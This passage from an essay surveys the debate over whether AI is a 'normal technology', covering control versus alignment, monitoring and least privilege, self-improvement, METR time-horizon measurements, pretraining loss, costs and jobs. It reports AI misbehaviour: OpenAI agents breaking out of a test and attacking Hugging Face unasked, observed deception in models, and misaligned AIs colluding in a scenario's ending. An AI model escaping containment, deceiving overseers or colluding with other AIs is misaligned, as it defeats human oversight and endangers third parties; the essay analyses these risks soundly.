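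Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, which leaves two ways to prevent a loss of control. People can keep capable systems from gaining dangerous power, or they can try to ensure that powerful systems act in human interests, which is the aim of *alignment* research. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on limiting power, but most people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from such a system, so they concentrate on alignment.

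Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve everything an AI system does. An employee who has to approve thousands of decisions a day will soon stop reading them, and competitors that skip the step will have lower costs. Instead, auditors can examine a system before release and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring can alert a person when the system departs from expected behaviour. They also borrow methods from engineering and computer security. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a system gets only the access that its task requires, so an AI that schedules nurses could read the rota but not the patients' records. A circuit breaker stops a system that crosses a set threshold, and designers can make a system's actions reversible. They predict that more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them, much as many factory workers now supervise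 machines.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that organisations will give AI important work only after it has done well in minor tasks. The owner of a robot that stole paperclips would shut it down long before anyone put a similar robot in charge of a factory. The paper therefore calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses.

This argument assumes that good behaviour in minor tasks predicts good behaviour in major ones. The assumption would fail if a system behaved well only until it had gained enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception, and safeguards outside the model can limit the damage if they miss it.

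It also assumes that companies test their systems on minor tasks first. The AI Futures Project replied with the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. X took it down briefly, and millions of people kept using it when it returned.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They became less confident after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they admit that they relied too much on companies to take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers build and test a model. They think known methods would have prevented the break-in, but they no longer treat controlling increasingly capable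 agents as a solved problem.

The admission weakens their wider case, because they had argued that the speed of invention mattered little so long as the risks came from deployment. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not protect against an agent that escapes during a test. They still think the incidents support their belief that danger will grow gradually and visibly, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks.

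### Phishing and downstream defences

For misuse, too, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer safeguards outside the model. A criminal who wants to trick employees of a large company into revealing their passwords could have a model search social media for personal details, pick out employees who have posted a lot about themselves and write each of them a friendly email. A marketing department could make the same requests. They become harmful because of how the criminal combines them, but only the criminal's own program shows that combination, so the request to write an email contains nothing that distinguishes fraud from marketing.

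A developer could train the model to refuse to write persuasive emails, but honest users would lose a useful tool. It could let the model see more about each user to judge their intentions, but that would violate least privilege and give thieves more personal data to steal. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences downstream of the model, where the attack reaches its victims. Email providers can filter suspicious messages, browsers can block fake websites, operating systems can prevent unauthorised access, and companies can train their staff. These defences were developed against human criminals, and they work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. For biological weapons, they would similarly concentrate on screening attempts to obtain what is needed to make them.

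They credit alignment with reducing harmful outputs and slowing down casual offenders, but warn that a model trained to refuse anything that might help an attacker would also be useless to defenders. Google, for example, has used language models to find potential security flaws in open-source software more effectively than with traditional methods.

Phishing suits this argument well because the attack has several stages and defenders have had decades to prepare. The argument fits less well when an agent carries out the whole attack, since the agent has access to the context that the email-writing model lacked. Kapoor and Narayanan now call cyberattacks an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously. In 2025 they thought that giving defenders AI tools often tilted the offence-defence balance toward defence. In 2026 they said more capable agents could plausibly upset that balance,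 though they were not yet certain.

### How this differs from the enterprise software view

Like the advocates of enterprise-style governance, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer rules about how people use AI to rules about models, and they think companies often lose business when they neglect safety. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber. Cruise fell behind partly because regulators took away its licence.

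But they don't expect the market to ensure safety in every industry. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies once competed at the expense of safety, because customers and workers could not easily judge the danger and the companies did not pay for the harm. Social media is their modern example. After a car crash, investigators can usually say whether the car was at fault, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause. Business software is easier to govern than social media because a victim can usually trace the harm to a company that can pay.

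Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to gather evidence early. They would require developers of high-stakes systems to disclose information about those systems, have companies report harmful incidents, and protect whistleblowers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about what AI will do when it works as its owners intend. They think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power are far more important than catastrophic risks. On one of his World Bank slides, Narayanan tells policymakers to worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence. A good contract between a software vendor and an employer does not help the employee whom the software replaces. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want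 stronger social safety nets, and suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.

They think regulation can spread technology as well as restrain it. In 2000, a US law made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. In 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly.

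### The resilience programme

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will soon agree about AI's future, so they look for policies that would still help if their own predictions were wrong. They don't trust estimates of the probability of catastrophe enough to base policy on them. They reject nonproliferation, partly because it would leave many products dependent on the same few models. In the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they propose four groups of measures to increase resilience:

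- **Protecting democracy:** support the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy that AI may weaken.
- **Building capacity:** fund research on AI's risks, require transparency from developers, bring more technical experts into government, and cooperate with other countries.
- **Preparing for specific harms:** set up early warning systems and incident reporting, protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and encourage defenders such as software developers to adopt AI.
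- **Spreading AI and authority over it:** promote competition and open-weight models, make AI widely available for defence, and divide oversight among several regulators.

They admit that spreading AI and authority over it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They think the other measures would help no matter what AI turns out to be, and the AI Futures Project also supports several of them. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and said it had to become central.

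Competition and open models are harder to agree on. People who fear superintelligence want a few closely supervised developers. Narayanan and Kapoor are more afraid of terrorists, monopolies and undemocratic governments, so they want many people to have powerful tools and nobody to control them all. The AI Futures Project doubts that distributing the tools so widely would help governments respond to a shock. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

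Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to spread AI cautiously and to be better prepared to change policy if AI's trajectory changes. A government could return oversight to a single regulator or relax its competition rules, but it could not take back a model's weights once they were published.

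## The case that advanced AI is not a normal technology

Derek Thompson considers "AI as Normal Technology" one of the wisest things written about AI, and he accepts most of its economics. In May 2026, he listed alarming things about AI that had also been true of earlier technologies. Railways created financial bubbles, Standard Oil and AT&T became monopolies, and the combustion engine eliminated farm jobs. Meatpacking and coal mining were dangerous for years before regulators imposed order. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

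Thompson's doubts are about safety. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he thinks AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't know about, and he expects this to happen quickly in many fields besides hacking and biology. He concludes that AI is abnormal, which he thinks would justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he doesn't say exactly which restrictions he wants.

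Slow adoption of AI by firms is good evidence about jobs and output, but it does not settle how dangerous AI is. An attacker can use AI without going through the slow process of adoption that firms do, and an accident can happen inside a laboratory even if the system has no customers.

Some attackers do face delays. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a terrorist who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials, access to specialised equipment and skills that come only with practice. A hacker faces far fewer such obstacles, so the argument from slow adoption has to be tested separately for each danger.

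### Where AI breaks the conditions for ordinary software

Contracts and lawsuits work well for business software when the harm is limited, local, reversible and traceable to someone who can pay, and when buyers can test the product first. People who think advanced AI is not a normal technology argue that some of its properties undermine these conditions.

The developers of a frontier model train it on a very broad range of material and find out afterwards what it can do, whereas the programmers of a payroll system decide what it will do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that new instructions or tools can change what a system can accomplish, so a test of one configuration may reveal little about another. This makes a buyer's own testing less reliable. A hospital, for example, might test a model that only answers questions and later connect it to the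 pharmacy's ordering system. Older software also surprises its makers, but usually by failing. A bug in a payroll program may produce the wrong wages, but it won't give the program new abilities such as hacking into banks. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

A model can also serve many harmful ends. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht gives the example of a model that tutors children well. Its general knowledge and skill at explaining could also help a dangerous criminal, and a developer can't easily remove the harmful use without damaging the tutoring. Such misuse may harm people who never bought or used the model.

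Leicht thinks product law handles this trade-off badly. A court that hears from one victim does not weigh the harm against the benefits to a million pupils. Legislators hear from separate interest groups about scams, pathogens and jobs, and each group wants its own restriction. Leicht expects these restrictions to accumulate as systems become more general. This has already happened in the EU's AI Act, which can apply general, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements to the same system.

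Leicht would rather regulate what goes into AI, such as the companies that build the models and the computing power they need, than tighten control of every use. He accepts that this would allow some preventable scams and other crimes. He also agrees that AI is in many ways a normal technology. His argument is therefore stronger against treating AI as enterprise software than against treating it like electricity, which also has too many uses for a single product rule to cover.

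Leicht's second argument is about responsibility for harm. When an ordinary tool causes harm, the user is to blame if they misused it, and the maker is to blame if they used it as advertised. An AI agent that works for many people at once, or from vague instructions, doesn't fit either case. Leicht cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who opposes strict liability, which would make developers liable even when they have been careful. Ball thinks such liability could stop developers from deploying agents at all, because they can't predict in detail what an agent will do.

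This is a weaker argument, because the law already deals with unpredictable agents. Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes, and Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's. Kapoor and Narayanan want legislators to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Harm remains traceable if the law names someone responsible in advance. Tracing harm becomes much harder when the agent runs on a copy of an open-weight model that an anonymous person has altered.

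AI models are cheap to copy because a developer has to train a model only once. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, the developer can then run more copies without repeating the training, whereas every human expert needs an education. The copies still need chips, electricity and maintenance, so a thousand copies don't amount to a thousand experts. But if a published model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall it, which makes mistakes harder to reverse.

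Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier. They conclude that restricting access gains too little time to be the main defence. Someone who thinks AI is abnormal could also conclude from this estimate that the safest time to deal with a dangerous ability is before anyone has built it. The two conclusions are compatible, and both make the months before public release important. Irreversible copying is not new. In the 1990s, when the American government tried to restrict encryption software, protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. But copied programs can now do much more than they could then.

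If thousands of companies build on the same model, a flaw in it can affect them all. Software without AI can also cause such widespread harm, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did, but a shared error of judgement could be harder to notice. CrowdStrike's customers knew at once that their computers had crashed, while banks that used the same model to assess loans might take months to discover that it was rejecting the wrong people.

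### Danger before the sale

The conditions for ordinary software depend on a vendor having sold something to a customer. Leicht points out that product rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, even though losing control of such a model is one of the most serious risks. No customer had been able to examine OpenAI's agents before they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares even this break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, a Cornell graduate student's experiment that infected about a tenth of the machines on the internet. The worm copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions, exploited flaws that many computers shared and did its damage while it was still an experiment. The foundation thinks society should expect such accidents, and even welcome them, because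 they can prompt institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks, as the worm did.

The worm could use only the methods its author had given it, while OpenAI's agents worked out for themselves how to reach Hugging Face. Sienicki and Sienicki would probably see this as a difference of degree. They note that earlier systems could plan, learn from feedback and copy themselves, and they doubt that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology. They call the difference "combinatorial", because general-purpose AI makes it easier to connect these functions and use them for many tasks. A system with several moderate abilities may achieve more than its results on any one test would suggest.

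But unusual properties alone do not justify special rules. Society coped with the CrowdStrike outage and the NotPetya attack because the harm was bounded. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a claim about catastrophe has to explain each step: how the failure would start, how it would spread, and why people could not stop it or recover from it. A scenario in which a model helps someone start a pandemic might meet that standard, but one in which a model crashes many computers probably wouldn't. The most ambitious argument that AI could cause unbounded harm relies on AI's ability to improve itself.

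### AI that helps build its successor

The AI Futures Project says its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over AI self-improvement. It expects AI systems to take over more and more of AI research until they need no human researchers, after which it expects progress to accelerate sharply. Governments would then have to regulate systems very different from those they had studied. According to Thompson, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark gives this kind of self-improvement a 60 percent chance by 2028.

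Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over research gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden moment, but doesn't find that reassuring. Height on Mount Everest also changes little from one millimetre to the next, it says, but the mountain is still dangerous to ski down. Narayanan has said that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, but progress could be continuous and still be too fast for courts and legislatures to keep up with.

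The two sides also disagree about what limits the speed of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the two decades that developers needed to make self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and that the cars took longer because they needed far more data than people do. It sees no reason why later systems couldn't learn from less data, perhaps even less than humans need. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent years seeing, moving and watching other people drive. Developers would also still have to show that a system that learned quickly was safe on public roads. AI research is less constrained by such testing, because a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time.

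Whether self-improvement takes off depends on how much work remains for people. Suppose AI instantly completes nine tenths of a research project. If the last tenth takes people as long as before, the project can go at most ten times as fast. If people still have to do half the project, it can go at most twice as fast. In the joint article in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team accepts that such bottlenecks will prevent a dramatic acceleration while AI automates only parts of research. They expect the acceleration when AI can do all of the research.

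Sienicki and Sienicki warn that other bottlenecks could remain even then. An AI system may propose a change to its successor, but someone has to show that the change is an improvement, implement it and check that it helps with further research. Experiments, chips, data and budgets can each slow this process. They cite AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that improved algorithms, including some components used to train AI, but say it did not demonstrate open-ended self-improvement.

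That is a fair reading of AlphaEvolve, but there is newer evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that models were already writing most of the code at major AI companies. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and he fears that AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses" in the years Congress may need to pass a law. Writing code is only part of research, since someone still has to decide which experiments are worth doing. But even without anything close to full self-improvement, institutions may struggle if each new model arrives before they have learned to deal with the previous one.

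### When the attacker is more capable than the defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor want to use methods from computer security to limit what AI systems can do. The AI Futures Project thinks these methods will work only while the systems remain close to human level. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who says that a good password will stop most attackers but nothing will stop Mossad, Israel's intelligence service.

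Ordinary computer security assumes that defenders can trust some of their own tools, that attackers have fewer resources than a state, and that attackers can't overthrow the legal order that protects their victims. An email provider, for example, doesn't have to worry that its spam filter will deliberately work against it. The AI Futures Project thinks a hostile superintelligence would make all these assumptions false. Intelligence agencies face some of the same problems, so they work hard to check that their own staff are loyal. Alignment is the equivalent for AI. The group accepts that control can gain time early on, but wants developers to use that time to make sure the systems have no reason to attack.

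Defenders would also have powerful AI. This is a good answer to the danger from criminals, but it answers the danger from misaligned AI only if the defenders' own systems are aligned. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China rely on misaligned AIs to protect them from each other, and the two AIs make a deal between themselves.

The argument holds only if AI can become much more capable than people in the ways that matter to security. Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence has no single scale, and they think human performance is close to the limit in some fields, including forecasting and persuasion. The AI Futures Project replies that size has no single scale either, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, even if it may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is. The group also sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level, since in most fields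 someone eventually surpasses the best people.

These replies show that far more capable AI is possible, but not that it is coming soon. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that if companies and governments invest enough in control, it can keep pace with AI's abilities.

### What remains without self-improvement

If AI never learns to improve itself, the AI Futures Project loses its main reason for expecting a sharp break within ten years. Its fallback argument is that AI only as capable as the most brilliant humans would still be hard to control, because it could think much faster than they do and companies could make as many copies as they liked. Even if such systems were fifty years away, the group says, people should prepare now for their children's sake.

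Thompson's concern about unplanned abilities, Leicht's concern about internal models and the danger of copied weights all depend on AI being able to help people cause very serious harm, but not on self-improvement. Amodei thinks one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, has already proved that AI is strategically important, because it showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He believes biological risks may soon follow.

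Amodei compares current AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with outside tests and a government power to block a model's release. He thinks the most powerful systems may later, perhaps soon, look more like nuclear materials, which would call for stricter rules. His current proposal is much stricter than the treatment of enterprise software, but governments already require approval for many other dangerous products.

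The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because a regulator knows what an aircraft is for, while a model has no single purpose. Anthropic's proposal therefore has testers look for four specific dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Only automated research is about self-improvement.

### Whether talk of catastrophe helps the industry

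Many of these warnings come from people who build or sell AI, which makes some critics suspicious. The debate intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the British science writer Ball (2026) accepts that both men were sincere but complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at his number. Ball wants urgent laws against the harms that AI already causes, such as fraud, child abuse images and political deepfakes, and fears that talk of extinction will draw attention away from them. He also suspects that such talk works as advertising, since a technology that could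 end civilisation must be very powerful. In a second essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he blames politicians and journalists for letting the industry set the terms of the debate.

The critics are especially concerned about who gets blamed. Sinha objects to reports of "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts", which make a company's failure sound like a decision by its software. Sinha traces the problem to 1955, when John McCarthy chose the term "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal, largely to distinguish his project from the rival field of cybernetics. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left its model a route to the internet, and concluded that "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place". Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, adds that OpenAI's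 account presents the company as the reluctant guardian of a powerful technology, and that most highly capable AI systems are actually predictable and easy to control.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

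A commercial motive is a reason to check a warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Some of the people giving these warnings have also left the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* makes the opposite complaint to Ball's. It argues that few people were ready to face what the Hugging Face attack implied, though its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

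Fear of AI also doesn't have to benefit AI companies. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) tells readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that AI companies are themselves a risk and could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base". Ball accuses Amodei of describing agents as a natural phenomenon, like a virus. In November, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it.

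The critics are right that "the AI went rogue" is a poor excuse. But if OpenAI neglected basic security, that strengthens the case for outside supervision of laboratories, even before they sell anything. Ball's worry about distraction is harder to answer, because legislatures can pass only so many laws. Leicht also thinks political support for AI regulation is limited, but he would rather use it to regulate powerful developers than to pass laws against each harm.

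### Where the two camps agree

*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" turned out to be closer than their readers had assumed. In July 2025, several members of the two camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to a joint article, which the two writing teams published in November.

Both groups thought AI might match or beat experts on all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet and that its spread through the economy was generally good. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, so they wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to keep current systems from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government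 decisions. They thought a secret burst of self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous, so they wanted the public to learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents.

The group had also described AI before "strong AGI" as mostly a tool that couldn't work on its own for long. That description looks less certain after 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack that nobody had asked for. The *AI 2027* team had allowed in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrived.

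They disagreed most about how strong AGI would be built. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it could not come from a laboratory alone, because a system would have to learn through long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of development. They expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. The three *AI 2027* authors thought automating AI research would be enough. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than the dates they had given in April.

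They also disagreed about benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor distrusted them, while the *AI 2027* group treated some as important evidence of how close AI was to automating its own research. Both groups wanted controls that would work on misaligned systems, but the *AI 2027* group expected every such control to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman. The two groups said they were working together on measurements that could show early which of the two futures was arriving.

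## Does AI improve and spread at the pace of earlier technologies?

Researchers have published many more measurements of AI since the two camps wrote their joint article, but most concern what models can do rather than how much people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow diffusion, not slow improvement in the models, so measurements of use test their prediction more directly.

### The length of task that AI can complete

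The best-known measure of AI's abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the same tasks. The time the professionals need is its measure of a task's difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group then fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the curve is

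p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and b is how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. The chance is higher on shorter tasks. If b is 1, for example, it reaches 80 percent on tasks a quarter as long as the horizon.

A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

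Horizons have grown very quickly. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. It used new, harder tasks because the old set had become too easy. According to METR (2026), only 31 of the old set's 228 tasks took a person eight hours or longer, and its results were unreliable above 16 hours.

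Even specialists have trouble forecasting this trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had scored about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her guess much too conservative. The November figure was only slightly above that guess. This comparison is rough because the tasks had changed in between, and the March score was itself very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

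METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

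METR's chart of AI time horizons can't be compared directly with the history of earlier technologies, because technologies like electricity had no time horizon to measure. The nearest parallel may be the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years for decades. AI's time horizons are doubling much faster. But computers took a long time to raise productivity, so fast technical progress can accompany slow economic change.

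### Benchmark tasks and real work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The group has therefore added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised. But models are improving at test design too. A year ago METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of newer models "borderline above the bar".

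OpenAI has published figures on how often agents complete the work its researchers delegate to them. In October, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed.

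Fitting METR's curve to the two October success rates lets us compare them with the benchmark. The 50 percent horizon is a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's best figure. The 80 percent horizon is only about 15 minutes, because the agents also fail at many short tasks.

Naam (2026) reached a similar result in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that, at 80 percent reliability, benchmarks give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI found for the same models in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google found. He derived the benchmark horizons from general capability scores, so the exact multiples are uncertain. Researchers may also ask agents to do things nobody could do, as Naam discusses. Still, a difference this large supports Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that reliability lags well behind capability. It doesn't support the stronger claim that agents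 are barely useful, because their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### Pretraining loss

Time horizons depend on which tasks the testers choose. *Pretraining loss* avoids that problem. During pretraining, the first stage of its development, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss on a text of N tokens is

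L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. *Perplexity* expresses the same thing as e^L. A model with a perplexity of 3 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among three equally likely tokens.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according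 to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

This apparent break in the pattern may have an ordinary cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. On that account, the line is steep partly because OpenAI made delayed progress all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test.

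Anthropic's loss curve, which the company published on 4 December, makes the catching-up explanation more plausible but not certain. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect this stage. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

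Conversely, two broad capability indexes, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that improving at this could raise a model's scores without changing its loss. Epoch AI did find an acceleration in other data, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest because a computer can check the answers.

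### Falling costs

A better model spreads faster if people can afford it. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that is much steeper than the average.

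AI is cheaper to start using than earlier technologies were. A family that wanted a personal computer in the early 1980s had to save for it, and a factory owner who wanted electric motors had to buy a whole set of machinery. But even if AI costs little, a hospital still has to retrain its staff, and a law firm still has to decide how to bill for work that takes a minute.

Lower prices also don't mean lower spending, because users switch to better models and give them more to do. 龙玥 (Long Yue) reported in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* that by mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher had agent usage worth more than $600 a day at list prices. By October the figure was $2,400.

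### Hours of use, productivity and jobs

An August 2024 survey, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI. Most used it infrequently, so it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. The survey's researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI was about 25 percent more productive than one without it.

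The same survey compared generative AI with the personal computer. AI reached 40 percent of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs had reached 20 percent after three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores how much people used each technology and how expensive a PC was. Someone who had spent a month's wages on a computer probably used it more than someone who had briefly tried a free chatbot. They conclude that AI adoption may even have been slower, depending on the measure. That is possible, but they don't report how many hours early owners used their PCs, so their argument shows only that the survey's comparison is unreliable.

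ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is now four years old. When Edison's first central station was that old, in 1886, electricity's large productivity gains were still more than three decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore expect the average American growth that Thompson noted in May 2026. The AI Futures Project would expect it too, because the group predicts a sharp break only after AI has automated AI research. Average growth is therefore not yet evidence for one view over the other.

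The job figures have started to look less ordinary. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly held back on hiring rather than dismissed workers.

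AI is a possible cause, according to the report. The timing gives some reason for doubt, because the decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, before many firms could have reorganised their work around it. Interest rates were also rising steeply, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. If AI is responsible for much of the later decline, it has affected employment far sooner than electricity affected productivity. Even then, the change would be gradual and fairly easy to miss, because employers don't issue redundancy notices when they simply advertise fewer jobs.

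### A prediction about forecasting

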